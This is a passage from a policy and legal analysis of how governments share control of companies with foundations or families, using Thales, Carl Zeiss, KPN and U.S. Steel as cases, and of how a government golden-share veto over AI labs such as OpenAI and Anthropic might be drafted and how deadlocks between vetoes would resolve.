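A more serious difference is how quickly disputes must be settled. Volkswagen's board rejected the plan in July and approved a revised version in September. The factories in question had production until at least 2031, so two months of bargaining did little harm. At an AI lab, a dispute over whether to release a model or accept emergency funding might have to end within days.

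No one at Volkswagen had a mission to defend. The families own their shares for their own benefit and can give up some profit to settle a dispute with the state. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation hold its powers for a charitable purpose, so they might have no right to weaken a safety commitment in return for the government's approval of a merger.

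## Other companies where governments share control with foundations or families

Lower Saxony's power at Volkswagen comes from ordinary votes and board seats, so it is only an indirect guide to how a special share would work. Three other European companies are closer to what an AI lab might face. At Thales, a French maker of defence electronics, the state holds a special share, and Dassault Aviation, an aircraft maker that the Dassault family controls, is also a shareholder. At the German optics company Carl Zeiss, two state ministers form the board of the foundation that owns the business. At KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, an independent foundation stopped a foreign takeover in 2013, after the state had given up its special share.

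### Thales: a special share and a contract

The French government created its special share in 1997, when the company was still Thomson-CSF, by a decree that converted one of the state's ordinary shares. Thales' *Articles of Association* (2024) list three rights:

- The economy minister must approve in advance before any investor, alone or with allies, goes above a tenth of the shares or votes, and again at each further tenth.
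- The government appoints a representative, whom the defence minister proposes, to sit on the board without a vote.
- The economy minister can oppose the sale or pledging of assets named in an annex to the decree.

An investor raising its stake from 8% to 25% would need consent twice, at 10% and at 20%. The third right protects particular assets even when nobody is trying to buy the company. It covers pledges because they can have the same result as a sale if the borrower defaults and the lender seizes the assets.

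This list is shorter than the one at Cable and Wireless and omits changes to the articles. The state hardly needs a special right over such changes because it is also a large ordinary shareholder, according to the end-of-2025 figures on Thales' *Investor Relations* page.

| | French state | Dassault Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the capital | 26.60% | 26.59% |
| Part of the votes | 36.35% | 29.91% |
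| Special share | Yes | No |
| Choice of chairman and chief executive | Must agree | Must agree |

The state has more votes because Thales gives two votes to each share that the same owner has held in registered form for at least two years. French law requires two thirds of the votes cast to approve a merger or change the articles, so the state can block either with its 36% at any turnout. Dassault can do so with its 29.9% only if turnout falls below about 90%.

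The special share covers decisions that shareholders don't ordinarily vote on, such as whether another investor may buy more shares or whether the board may sell a particular asset.

The special share also limits Dassault, which has 29.91% of the votes and would need the minister's approval to pass 30%. Thales' *Document d'enregistrement universel 2023* (2024) shows that Dassault acquired about 2.2 million more shares in 2023, yet its voting power stayed at 29.92%. Dassault held 10.4 million shares in bearer form, which do not earn double votes. The special share may be one reason Dassault stayed below 30%, but French takeover rules also impose duties at that threshold, so the numbers alone can't prove that Dassault was avoiding a request to the minister.

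#### What the two shareholders agreed

The French state has a shareholders' agreement with Dassault, another powerful shareholder in Thales, because the state's special share does not settle how the two will work together. According to Thales, they choose the chairman and chief executive by mutual agreement, each has a representative on every board committee, and the board has four external directors, whom the company considers independent. Another agreement protects national strategic interests, and a third is between the state and Thales.

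Thales' board has 16 directors. Four are external and three represent employees or employee shareholders, which leaves nine for the state and Dassault. Thales' *Brochure de convocation* (2026) lists the proposed renewal of four directors whom Dassault had put forward. If those are all of Dassault's directors, the state has five, and neither has a majority alone. Together they have nine of the 16 votes, a bare majority.

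The chairman has no casting vote, so a tied proposal fails, whereas Anthropic's rule before its listing let the chief executive break some ties. Having no casting vote suits a company whose two main shareholders have to choose the chairman together, since neither has to worry that the other's favourite will decide close votes.

#### The argument over what the share was for

The main public argument about the special share came during the company's privatisation. After an attempt to sell the whole Thomson group collapsed in December 1996, the government invited bids for its controlling interest in Thomson-CSF and refused management's request for a stock market flotation. The Independent's *France to auction stake in Thomson* reported that the special share was meant to keep some political control and prevent the company's break-up.

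In the end the government brought in industrial partners. Alcatel took 16.4%, Dassault Industries 6% and Aerospatiale 4%, and the state's stake fell from 58.3% to 42.9%. According to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the defence minister promised that the special share would let the state set the direction of all the company's strategic objectives. The company's new president, Denis Ranque, took the opposite view at the shareholder meeting in June 1998, saying of governments, "They are there to approve our activities, not drive them," according to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon.

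Ranque described the legal position more accurately than the minister did. None of the three rights lets a minister tell Thales what to develop. The state instead influences strategy through its directors, its say over the chief executive and its defence orders. It gave up its majority to bring in the partners, and they accepted that a minister would control who could join them.

Public examples of a minister refusing consent under the share are hard to find, though the share may still deter buyers who expect a refusal. Thales provides much better evidence about how to divide rights than about what happens when the state uses them. Its contract is a useful model for an AI lab. A government that took a special share in OpenAI could sign a similar agreement with the foundation on committee seats, information and the choice of a chief executive, so that the two don't first discover their differences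 during a crisis. But if they had to choose the chief executive jointly and couldn't agree on anyone, the lab would have no permanent leader.

### Carl Zeiss: ministers inside the foundation

Ernst Abbe, a scientist and entrepreneur, founded the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung in 1889. The foundation is the sole shareholder of Carl Zeiss AG and the glassmaker SCHOTT AG. Its purposes are to keep both companies running and to promote science and other public causes.

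The board of the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung consists of the two ministers responsible for universities in the states of Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia, according to the foundation's statutes (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2021). In March 2026 these were Petra Olschowski and Christian Tischner (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2026). The ministers hold their seats because of their public office, but as board members they must protect only the interests of the foundation and its companies. They must compensate the foundation if they harm it intentionally or through gross negligence.

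A separate Shareholder Council of three people, not the ministers, votes the foundation's shares. The council's chairman must sit on both companies' supervisory boards and should chair them. The table follows the 2021 edition of the statutes. Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *CZS Statut* (2024), a later German edition, still lists the ministers' body and the council separately.

| Decision | Two ministers | Shareholder Council |
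|---|---|---|
| Choosing the council | Appoint all three members, two of them on outside proposals | May propose its chairman |
| Voting the shares | May comment beforehand | Decides |
| Choosing supervisory directors | May reject a candidate for an important reason | Proposes candidates |
| Paying dividends to the foundation | Decide how to spend them | Sets the amount within fixed limits |
| Selling shares in a company | Each minister can veto | Each member can veto |
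| Changing the statutes | Decide, with the supervisory authority's approval | May comment and sue |

#### How the statutes keep politics out

Several rules stop the ministers from packing the council. Members need experience of managing or supervising international companies. A science-funding association and the national association of chambers of commerce each propose one member. The ministers can reject a proposal only for an important reason, which they must give to the association that made it. The association then has four weeks to propose someone else.

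The ministers also need an important reason to dismiss a member early, but a dismissal takes effect at once and stands until a final court ruling overturns it. Two ministers acting together could therefore remove a council member before a crucial vote, even if a court later overturned the dismissal.

The rules on dividends are stricter. The ministers award the foundation's grants, so they might want the companies to pay large dividends, but the council decides how much to take. It must stay within a range that depends on the share of a company's assets financed by equity. If that share is 45% and the company earns €1 billion, the council can take between €50 million and €140 million. If the share is 20% or less, the council can take nothing.

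The foundation may sell shares only to save one of the companies from a threat to its existence, and both ministers and all three council members must consent. Each minister therefore has a veto over such a sale, much like that of a special share, but so does each council member.

The ministers can amend the statutes only if changed conditions make a provision unworkable or put it in obvious conflict with the founder's intentions. They must give written reasons, and the state authority that supervises foundations must approve. Nobody may change the foundation's purposes. Any employee of the companies has twelve months to challenge an amendment in court. So do several others, including Abbe's descendants to the third generation who live in Germany. These rights are much broader than those at the AI labs. An OpenAI employee who thought the OpenAI Foundation had betrayed its mission would ordinarily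 have to persuade an attorney general to act.

#### The expropriation of 1948

The foundation faced its most severe test on 1 June 1948, when the government expropriated the businesses of Carl Zeiss and Schott in Jena, in the Soviet occupation zone. The foundation then took a new legal seat at Heidenheim in West Germany, and the two companies established themselves in the west.

The foundation's public administrator could no longer do its job there, so the companies' managers exercised its rights for about eleven years. On 1 July 1959 they handed those rights to Baden-Württemberg's education ministry. After German reunification in 1990, Carl Zeiss and Schott recovered significant parts of their old businesses, and Jena became a second seat of the foundation.

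The eastern authorities did not yield, and no clause in the statutes could have made them. A public role inside a foundation offers little protection against a government that is willing to take the company. But the foundation survived because someone stepped in when its administrator could not act. It is just as striking that the managers were willing to give the power back after eleven years of exercising the rights of the body that was supposed to oversee them.

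Under the 2021 statutes, the Shareholder Council stands in for the ministers if they cannot act "for objective reasons", and it must try to restore a working administration. This provision probably doesn't cover a simple disagreement. Both ministers must vote on every resolution, and the chair has no casting vote, though the council's chairman does. If the ministers disagree, probably nothing changes. This does little harm for most of their duties, since the companies can keep operating during a dispute over, for example, a research grant.

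### KPN: a foundation in place of the state

On 9 August 2013, América Móvil, the telecoms group of the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim, announced a bid for KPN (AFM, *América Móvil announces tender offer for all shares of KPN*, 2013). It already held just under 30% of the company and offered €2.40 a share for the rest, about €7.2 billion in total. The Dutch state no longer had a special share that it could use to stop the bid.

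KPN had given a foundation, the Foundation Preference Shares B KPN, an option to buy a large number of voting preference shares. Connectivity Business News traces the foundation to the government's first privatisation of the company. The foundation exists to protect the interests of KPN and everyone connected with it, including shareholders, employees, unions, customers and Dutch society.

Foundation Preference Shares B KPN expressed concern about América Móvil's intentions on 13 August 2013. Sixteen days later, it exercised its option and received 4,258,098,272 new shares (*Press releases*, 2013). Telecompaper's *KPN foundation blocks America Movil bid* (2013) puts its holding at half of the votes minus one.

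The foundation's option made América Móvil's bid almost hopeless. Suppose KPN had 100 votes before the option was exercised, 30 of them América Móvil's. The foundation would receive 99 new votes, and América Móvil's share of the vote would drop from 30% to about 15%. If América Móvil then bought another 60 votes, it would have 90 out of 199, still fewer than the foundation's 99. It could win a majority only by buying every remaining ordinary share.

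#### Why the bidder gave up

The foundation complained that América Móvil had announced its bid without first consulting KPN, according to KPN (2013). It was also uneasy about América Móvil's position on the €8.1 billion sale of KPN's German business, E-Plus, to Telefónica Deutschland, which the foundation supported.

América Móvil abandoned the bid in October and said the foundation had made it "impossible", Connectivity Business News reported. The company kept its existing stake. In November, about ten weeks after acquiring the preference shares, the foundation asked KPN to call a shareholder meeting to cancel them. Telecompaper's *KPN foundation to give up controlling stake* (2013) reports that the foundation reserved the right to act again.

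VCPost's *KPN foundation to give up shares in Royal KPN post-Slim bid* (2013) reported that the foundation had also thought the price too low. KPN's shares were trading at €2.48 by then, slightly above the withdrawn offer. This weakly supports the foundation's view, because many other things can move a share price in three months, but shareholders at least had not suffered an obvious loss.

According to the same report, the economy minister, Henk Kamp, considered the bid a threat to national security. The government therefore got a result it seems to have wanted without using a veto of its own, but it was lucky that the foundation agreed. If the foundation had been satisfied with América Móvil's plans, the minister could not have used the foundation's option, and would have had to rely on some other law or bargain with the bidder.

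#### The limits on the option

According to Reuters' summary of the case law, Dutch courts allow such a foundation to use its option only against a threat to the company's continuity or independence, and to hold the preference shares for no more than two years. In 1999 the courts let the fashion house Gucci issue shares to a trust to resist its French rival LVMH, and said that a bidder had a duty to consult its target. The KPN foundation's complaint about the lack of consultation closely matches that ruling. The limits have some force, since a court ruled against another foundation in 2006.

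These limits answer the common objection that managers use protective devices to avoid ever facing a buyer. KPN's foundation could delay a bidder and force it to negotiate, but it could not have held half of the votes permanently. A typical special share has no such time limit, and the British government's special share in Cable and Wireless lasted almost two decades.

### Government inside the foundation, beside it or replaced by it

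| | Carl Zeiss | Thales | KPN in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of government | Inside the foundation | Beside another large shareholder | Replaced by a foundation |
| Government's main right | Appoints the people who vote the shares | Approves large shareholders; opposes sales of listed assets | None through the company |
| Other controller | The Shareholder Council | Dassault Aviation | The foundation, once it used its option |
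| Main test | Expropriation in 1948 | Argument over the state's role in the 1990s | Foreign takeover bid |
| Who yielded | The foundation lost its eastern factories, and its managers later returned power to a ministry | The state gave up its majority but kept its veto | The bidder withdrew |

None of these tests involved a government and a mission-driven foundation trying to block each other. At KPN the minister and the foundation were on the same side. Dassault is a commercial partner and can trade one advantage for another. The cases are therefore better evidence about how to keep two controllers from interfering with each other than about how to end a deadlock between them.

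Putting the government inside the foundation does the most to avoid conflict between the two. The ministers in the Zeiss foundation have few vetoes of their own over the companies, and they must serve the same purpose as everyone else in the foundation. An American version might let public officials appoint some of Anthropic's trustees from candidates proposed by scientific bodies, and reject a candidate only for a stated reason. The officials would influence who controlled the board but would have no say over a particular model or merger.

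Giving a government official a seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board would be a much bigger step than the Zeiss arrangement, because that board picks OpenAI Group's directors, while the Zeiss ministers cannot pick their companies' directors. The official would also face a sharper conflict of interest if the same government was regulating OpenAI or buying its models. The recusal that the foundation promised for Paul Christiano, who also advised the Commerce Department, would be harder to arrange for an official who sat on the board solely to represent the government.

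An option like KPN's could suit a lab mainly worried about a change of ownership. At Anthropic, it could protect the general vote after the founders' Class F share lapses, when a buyer might otherwise collect enough Class A shares to choose three directors. It would go unused until then, and no minister would have to approve anything. It can also work quickly, since KPN's foundation used its option 20 days after the bid.

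The option works by outvoting other shareholders, so it cannot block decisions that don't go to a shareholder vote. It could not stop a board from releasing a model or, in many cases, from selling a single important asset. Thales' special share does cover assets, because the French government named them in advance. An AI lab would find that harder, since the model most worth protecting in two years may not exist when the lawyers write the list.

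## Writing the government's consent rights into the charter

A lawyer drafting a golden share for an AI lab would probably start with the one the US government obtained in U.S. Steel in June 2025. It was the government's first, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a 2026 analysis in the Harvard Law Review. The share's terms are very broad, and within three months the White House was relying on it to change a company decision.

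### The U.S. Steel share

Japan's Nippon Steel announced in December 2023 that it would buy U.S. Steel. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign takeovers, found that the purchase threatened national security, and President Biden blocked it in January 2025. Trump reopened the review and approved the deal in June, after the companies signed a national security agreement. Nippon Steel now owns all the ordinary shares. According to the law firm Cravath, the government has one Class G share, which it cannot sell or transfer and which brings it no economic benefit.

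Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reprints the list of consent matters in the June 2025 charter:

| What U.S. Steel may not do without consent | Until |
|---|---|
| Change any part of its charter, with one exception | No end date |
| Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad | No end date |
| Reduce, waive or delay its promised investments | No end date |
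| Close, idle or sell the Granite City plant, except temporarily or in an emergency | June 2027 |
| Do the same at any other production site | June 2035 |
| Depart from the monitoring agencies' recommendations on trade cases | No end date |
| Make a material purchase of a competing American business | No end date |
| Let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a market index | No end date |
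| Accept direct aid from the Japanese government, with some exceptions | No end date |
| Cut employees' base salaries | June 2030 |
| Make material changes to where it gets raw materials and steel, with some exceptions | No end date |

Anything the company does without the required consent is void from the start. If it sold a plant without that consent, the buyer might have to give it back.

Several of these vetoes work as orders. U.S. Steel has to follow the agencies' recommendations because it may not depart from them without consent. The rule on prices sets a minimum, and the rule on investments requires the company to spend the money. A similar clause at an AI lab, such as one barring it from withdrawing a model from government use, would let the government keep a model running after the lab's directors had decided it was unsafe.

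The list also does not stop Nippon Steel from selling its shares in the company, because it binds the company but not its owner. The national security agreement may cover such a sale, but it is confidential.

While Trump is president, consent must come from him or someone he designates. At any other time, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. In his November 2025 *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), Trump designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights and appointed David Shapiro, another Commerce Department official, to the board. The letter cites a newer version of the charter, which places these rights in the terms of the Class G share.

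What will happen under the next president is less certain. A White House official told CNBC that future presidents could exercise the veto themselves or designate someone else, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). The June charter instead gave the veto to the two departments. The difference matters, even though a president appoints both secretaries, because a transaction could be void if the wrong official signed the consent. A lab's charter should therefore give the consent right to one office and name no individuals.

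### The threat over Granite City

In early September 2025, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, where it had shut down the last working blast furnace in 2023. Operations would end in November, but the plant's 800 or so workers would keep their jobs and pay, Fortune (2025) reported.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told U.S. Steel that Trump would use the golden share to stop the company from ending slab processing at the plant. On 19 September, U.S. Steel announced that it would keep supplying slabs to the plant "indefinitely". The White House then said it had blocked the company's decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to the Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). U.S. Steel would not discuss that claim.

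The Harvard Law Review analysis treats this as a use of the veto, but the White House described only a threat. It is unclear whether the veto applied. The charter covers closing or idling the plant, except for temporary idling, while U.S. Steel planned to stop production but keep paying the workers. The United Steelworkers union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, and the company said it was complying in full. If U.S. Steel had resisted, a court might have had to decide what "idle" meant.

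U. S. Steel restarted one of the plant's two blast furnaces in March and hired about 400 people, citing customer demand (U. S. Steel, 2026). The government's threat probably kept the plant running through the autumn, but it is hard to know how much the threat contributed to the restart.

An AI lab might find such a threat even harder to resist, because it depends on the same government for export permissions and contracts.

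### Where to put the right

The government's right could be attached to a share, exercised through a seat on the foundation or Trust, or written into a contract or statute. These options differ mainly in what happens if the company ignores the right and in who can change it.

The government's consent rights are hardest to ignore when they attach to a share whose terms are in the charter, because an act that breaches the charter is ordinarily void. Those terms also bind future directors and are open to public inspection. Their main weakness, which Volkswagen's planned carve-out exposed, is that they may not reach subsidiaries, so they should cover subsidiaries as well as the parent.

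A seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board or among Anthropic's trustees would give the government a vote but no veto. One trustee in five could be outvoted every time, and would owe duties to the Trust's purpose. Holding seats at several labs creates another problem. American Action Forum points out that antitrust law bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors, but two officials on rival boards would still represent the same government. They might try to manage the industry as a whole. A veto creates less of this risk because its holder doesn't attend board meetings, though requests for consent would still reveal both labs' plans.

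A contract is quicker to write than a charter provision and easier to keep confidential. The government has long made its approval of foreign takeovers conditional on board rights and vetoes over some operating decisions, as Cravath notes, without needing to own shares. But if a lab breaks a contract by selling an asset, the buyer may keep the asset and leave the government with a claim against the lab.

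Delaware courts have also been suspicious of contracts that take power away from a board. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters Pension*, a 2024 case about the investment bank Moelis, a judge held that arrangements removing a significant part of the board's authority belong in the charter. Delaware amended its law that year to allow many such contracts with shareholders, but putting the veto in the charter still leaves less room for legal dispute.

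The Harvard Law Review analysis argues for shares over ordinary security agreements because such agreements usually set fixed limits, whereas a share lets the company persuade the government to consent to a particular action. That is an advantage, but it comes from the consent procedure, which a contract can also include. The article also argues that a share obliges the company to act loyally towards the government as a stockholder. This is doubtful in Delaware, where courts generally treat the special rights of preferred stock as a matter of contract.

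A statute is the only option for labs that refuse to cooperate. When the government and the lab are both willing, the best arrangement is probably a share that carries the veto and a contract that sets out the details, such as what information the lab must send with a request for consent.

### Which decisions to cover

The most important test for each government consent right is whether it would take away the nonprofit's or trust's main power, which at both labs is the power to choose directors.

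| Decision that needs consent | Would the veto take away the foundation's or Trust's main power? |
|---|---|
| Sale of control | No. It could stop them from giving the power up, but not from using it |
| Transfer of model weights | No |
| Relocation | No |
| Model release | No, though at OpenAI it would overlap with the safety committee's right to halt releases |
| Appointment of directors | Yes. They could not fill a seat without the government's agreement |
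| Change of mission | No, unless they want to change it themselves |

#### Directors

At Anthropic, a government that could reject candidates could deny the Trust its majority by keeping one of the Trust's seats empty. At OpenAI Group, the foundation might want to replace five of the nine directors to stop a dangerous project. If the government refused every replacement, the remaining four would run the company. The foundation could remove them too, but then the company would have no board.

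Giving the government its own director, as at U.S. Steel, does less damage but can still end a trust's board majority. Anthropic's Trust fills four of seven board seats, so an eighth seat for the government would leave the Trust with exactly half. To keep its majority, the Trust would have to fill five seats on a board of nine. At OpenAI Group, the foundation would still choose nine of ten directors.

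#### Control

A clause requiring the government's consent for any change in who has the power to choose most of the directors would be better than one based on the percentage of shares sold. At both labs, that power could pass to someone else without any sale of ordinary shares, so a clause based on share sales would miss the most important changes.

Sales between shareholders are harder to control. Under Delaware law, a new transfer restriction binds existing shares only if their holders agree to it or vote for it. A lab that wants to limit how much of its stock anyone can buy would do best to adopt the limit before its shares are widely held, which is no longer possible at Anthropic.

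#### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Declaring a transfer void does little good once the recipient has a copy. The veto therefore has to apply before the transfer, so the government would need advance notice.

The clause also has to avoid interfering with ordinary business. AI companies routinely run their models in other companies' data centres, so a veto over every movement of weights would give the government a say in each hosting contract. The veto could instead cover transfers that let someone else run the model outside the lab's control, including publication of the weights.

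A clause could cover "the five most capable models the company has trained." Unlike the fixed annex at Thales, this definition would stay current as the company trained new models. People could still disagree about which models are the most capable, so the contract should specify a test.

#### Relocation, releases and mission

The location of a lab's headquarters is easy to define but may matter little if its researchers and computers are elsewhere. Its legal home matters more, because if Anthropic reincorporated abroad, Delaware's rules on public benefit corporations would no longer apply. U.S. Steel can reincorporate in any American state without the government's consent, and a lab could have the same freedom unless the designer wants to keep it under Delaware law.

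Model releases are the least suitable decisions for a government share to cover. Labs release models often, a delay of weeks is costly, and the government may soon have a regulator to oversee releases. Frequent requests for consent would also give the government frequent chances to ask for something in return.

A government veto over changes to the mission would make a hostile rewrite harder. It would also make an outdated mission harder to correct, even if the lab's directors, shareholders and foundation all wanted to change it.

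#### The rest of the charter

U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to change almost any part of its charter. This matters little at a company with one shareholder, but AI labs keep raising money. A company that runs out of authorised shares must amend its charter before it can issue more, so the same clause would give the government a veto over many funding rounds. The government needs consent rights only over changes to the terms of its own share and to the rules on who chooses the directors.

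### Who must agree to create the share

The charter amendment that creates the share needs the approval of the board and the shareholders, and may also need a separate vote of any class whose rights it reduces. Delaware's Supreme Court read this last requirement narrowly in a 2024 case about Fox and Snap. The separate vote protects rights specific to the class, so a class doesn't get one merely because its shares become less attractive.

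Many listed companies' charters let the board create new preferred shares without a shareholder vote. If Anthropic's charter does too, four Trust directors might be able to issue a narrow special share even if the founders objected.

#### At OpenAI

The foundation's existing consent rights would cover a special share that elected a director and might cover one with narrower rights, so OpenAI Group should get the foundation's approval in either case.

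The amendment would also need a majority of shareholders' votes. If each share had one vote, the foundation and Microsoft together had that majority when the restructuring closed. If Microsoft's stake has since shrunk by the same proportion as the foundation's, the two now have about 47% and would need support from other shareholders.

The foundation would have to notify both attorneys general before consenting to a government director, and almost certainly before consenting to a government veto over appointments. A veto over a move abroad might not require notice, but the foundation should probably give it in every case. An attorney general could reasonably ask how the mission benefits when the foundation gives the government part of its rights for nothing.

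#### At Anthropic

Anthropic has already amended its charter to add a special share, called Class T. It did so at the end of its Series C funding round, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company had no public shareholders at the time.

If the board proposed the amendment, the founders could now win the general vote with Class F. A government share with narrow rights would probably not need a separate vote of any class. But if the government could reject directors, the Trust should get its own vote as the Class T holder, and employees might get one through Class E. Broader government rights over the Trust would therefore let more people block the share.

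#### Stock exchange rules

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, forbids listed companies to disparately reduce or restrict the voting rights of existing public shareholders. Its staff have applied this rule to investors who received board seats out of proportion to their investment. Giving the government a director at Anthropic could break the rule if the government paid nothing. A veto without a board seat is a less obvious breach because public shareholders would keep all their votes, but the government could still block a merger they had approved. Anthropic would have to ask Nasdaq for a ruling first. Anthropic's exemptions as a controlled company cover matters such as independent directors, not this rule.

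The rule protects people who already own listed shares, so a company can list with an unusual structure already in place, as Anthropic did. OpenAI could still do this because it plans to list in 2027. After listing, it would have the same problem as Anthropic.

#### The government's side

The government also needs legal authority to take the share. At U.S. Steel this came from the law on foreign takeovers, which lets the executive branch negotiate conditions when a deal threatens national security. OpenAI and Anthropic have no foreign buyer, but the law also covers some foreign investments in sensitive technology that fall short of a takeover. A large investment from abroad might therefore let the government negotiate for a share.

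A lab's offer to give the government a share may not be enough without action by Congress. American Action Forum argues that Congress would have to create a wealth fund and designate an agency to receive and hold OpenAI's proposed gift of equity. A share with no economic value needs no fund, but Congress should still specify which office may hold it and for what purpose.

### What should limit the veto

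Actions on the June 2025 list at U.S. Steel require the government's written consent, but the government has no deadline and need not give reasons. It can therefore block an action by not replying. A deemed-consent clause, which treats silence by a deadline as approval, would prevent this. The deadline also affects how the two sides bargain, so drafters need to choose its length carefully.

Requiring the government to give written reasons for refusing consent is useful only if the charter limits what those reasons can be. If the only limit were "national security", almost any reason would qualify. A clause could instead allow refusal only if the buyer could not protect the model weights from theft, or if a hostile government would gain influence over the lab. A judge could then check whether a refusal met either ground.

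It is important to settle in advance who can go to court, because the usual law gives a company little help. At U.S. Steel, a court cannot review the president's finding of a threat to national security, although constitutional claims and some challenges to an agreement's terms remain possible. The government's share in a lab would not have to rest on that law, but a company generally cannot sue the federal government in state court without the government's permission. A breach-of-contract claim in federal court usually wins money, which would not let a blocked merger go ahead.

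The charter can avoid much of this by making the limits part of the veto. A refusal that gives no permitted reason would then have no effect, so the lab could go ahead and the government would have to go to court to stop the deal. Buyers might still hesitate to complete a purchase while the government was threatening to sue, so the charter should also provide for a fast ruling.

The duties that courts impose on controlling shareholders would probably not restrain the government. Under Delaware's 2025 corporate law amendments, a shareholder who can neither cast most of the votes nor choose most of the directors needs at least a third of the voting power to count as controlling. The government would have no voting power. *Contract Rights and Control* (Fisch, 2025) proposes a test for when contractual rights alone should make their holder a controller. Unless the law comes to treat such rights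 as control, the government will have only the duties stated in the charter.

The government would also find its own rights hard to enforce in some cases. Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his ‘golden share’?*, considered the government's enforcement options relatively weak. A clause that makes unauthorised acts void helps with a merger or a sale of shares, but does little about a leaked model.

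The share should be non-transferable, as at U.S. Steel, so that the government cannot sell its veto to a rival or give it to a friendly investor. It should also expire, because a list of dangerous decisions written in 2026 may make little sense by 2036. A fixed expiry date does give buyers a reason to wait, as the bids for British electricity companies showed. Renewal every five years, with the same approvals as the original share, would force everyone to review the list.

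### A narrow and a broad version

The narrow version below is meant to cover only what existing law misses, and it leaves the foundation or Trust in charge of the board. The broad version follows U.S. Steel more closely.

**Narrow version.** The company and its subsidiaries need the written consent of the Secretary of Commerce to:

1. change who has the power to choose most of the directors, or let a new owner acquire more than half of the shareholder votes, counting any shares it has an option to buy;
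2. let anyone else run one of the company's five most capable models outside the company's control;
3. move the company's legal home outside the United States;
4. change these terms.

The Secretary has 30 days to refuse and must give a written reason from a list in the charter. Silence counts as consent, and a refusal without a listed reason has no effect. The share cannot be transferred and expires after five years unless everyone who approved it renews it.

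**Broad version.** The company and its subsidiaries need the written consent of the President, or someone the President designates, to:

1. let any investor own more than 10% of the shares;
2. sell or share any important asset, including a model;
3. release or withdraw an advanced model;
4. appoint or dismiss a director or the chief executive;
5. move the headquarters or any major research site;
6. change the mission or any other part of the charter.

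There is no deadline, no need for reasons and no expiry date.

The narrow version names the Commerce Department because it already tests advanced models. But the department also controls exports, so it could trade a favour in one area for a concession in another. An office with no other business with the labs would be more independent but would know less about AI.

### Selling 30% of a lab

Suppose Larkfield, the company from the first example, has become an AI lab with 700 million ordinary shares. The trust still elects three of Larkfield's five directors. Larkfield agrees to sell 300 million new shares at $100 each to an American investment firm that owns no other AI business. The firm will pay $30 billion and hold 30% of the shares and votes. Larkfield's charter authorises only 800 million shares, so Larkfield must amend it before the sale.

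Under the narrow version, the government has no say because the trust still chooses most of the directors, the buyer has far less than half of the votes, and no model leaves Larkfield's control. Under the broad version, the government can stop the sale in two ways, by refusing to let the buyer pass 10% or by refusing the charter amendment. It can also leave the request unanswered until the buyer gives up.

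Small changes to the deal would bring it within the narrow version:

| Term of the deal | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer acquires 30% of the shares | No consent needed | Consent needed |
| Charter authorises more shares | No consent needed | Consent needed |
| Buyer gets an option to reach 55% | Consent needed | Consent needed |
| Buyer gets a copy of Larkfield's best model to run itself | Consent needed | Consent needed |
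| Buyer's nominee takes one of the two investor seats | No consent needed | Consent needed |
| Buyer's nominee takes a new sixth seat | Consent needed, because the trust would elect only three of six | Consent needed |

Under the narrow version, if the government objected to the buyer receiving a copy of the model, it would have to explain within 30 days why the buyer could not keep the weights safe. Larkfield could then drop that term and complete the rest of the sale. Under the broad version, the government could hold up the whole $30 billion sale until Larkfield agreed to something unrelated, such as giving an agency early access to its next model.

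The narrow version does not cover investors who have influence without formal control. An investor that has supplied $30 billion, for instance, could hint that it will not invest again unless Larkfield releases a delayed model soon. A duty to notify the government of any holding above 10%, with no veto attached, would at least let the government identify such investors.

The same 30% stake would give a buyer different rights at the two real labs. At OpenAI Group, the buyer would own more shares than the foundation but could not appoint any directors. At Anthropic, a buyer of 30% of the Class A shares would have only about 15% of the general vote, and a buyer of Class N shares would have almost none. Whoever drafts a special share therefore has to specify whether each percentage refers to shares or votes, and of which class.

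## Resolving conflicting vetoes and deadlock

A lab can comply with vetoes from both a foundation and a government by leaving things as they are, because a veto only blocks an action. If the foundation rejects one merger partner and the government rejects another, the lab stays independent. The result of a disagreement therefore depends on the default outcome, so the designer's main task is to choose that default.

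### Choosing the default outcome

The effect of giving both the foundation and the government a veto depends on which decision they can veto. If releasing an advanced model requires both to agree, either can keep it off the market, but if withdrawing a released model requires both to agree, either can keep it in service.

Suppose a lab discovers a month after launch that its model helps users break into hospital computers. Under the withdrawal rule, a government whose agencies depend on the model could keep it running by refusing consent, even if the foundation and every director wanted to switch it off. The broad charter for Larkfield has this flaw because it requires the government's consent both to release and to withdraw a model.

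Before launch, keeping a model unreleased is the safer default because the lab can still release it later, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Delay does reduce revenue and postpone whatever good the model would do. After launch the choice is harder, since people may rely on the model and a sudden withdrawal could hurt them. A sensible compromise would let the lab's board suspend a model at once without anyone else's consent, and require agreement only to restore it.

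Careless drafting can still produce a real contradiction. Suppose a lab needs the government's consent to close a research site and the foundation's consent to fund the site for another year. If both refuse, the lab breaches its charter whatever it does. Drafters should therefore check that, for every decision requiring consent, the lab has a lawful option if nobody consents.

A default also changes how people behave before any deadlock. *Mehra v. Teller*, a 2021 Delaware case, involved a consumer goods company whose agreement dissolved it automatically if its two managers, Sanjiv Mehra and Jonathan Teller, deadlocked. Dissolution would divide the assets by stake, and Teller owned the larger one. While the company continued, Mehra had a right to equal payouts above a certain level. Teller deliberately created a deadlock, and the judge held that he had breached no duty, according to McCarter's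 *Court of Chancery Confirms No Breach of Fiduciary Duty*. Someone who prefers the default to any likely deal has little reason to negotiate. At an AI lab, a default of not releasing a model strengthens whichever veto holder is more cautious.

### Two vetoes on one line

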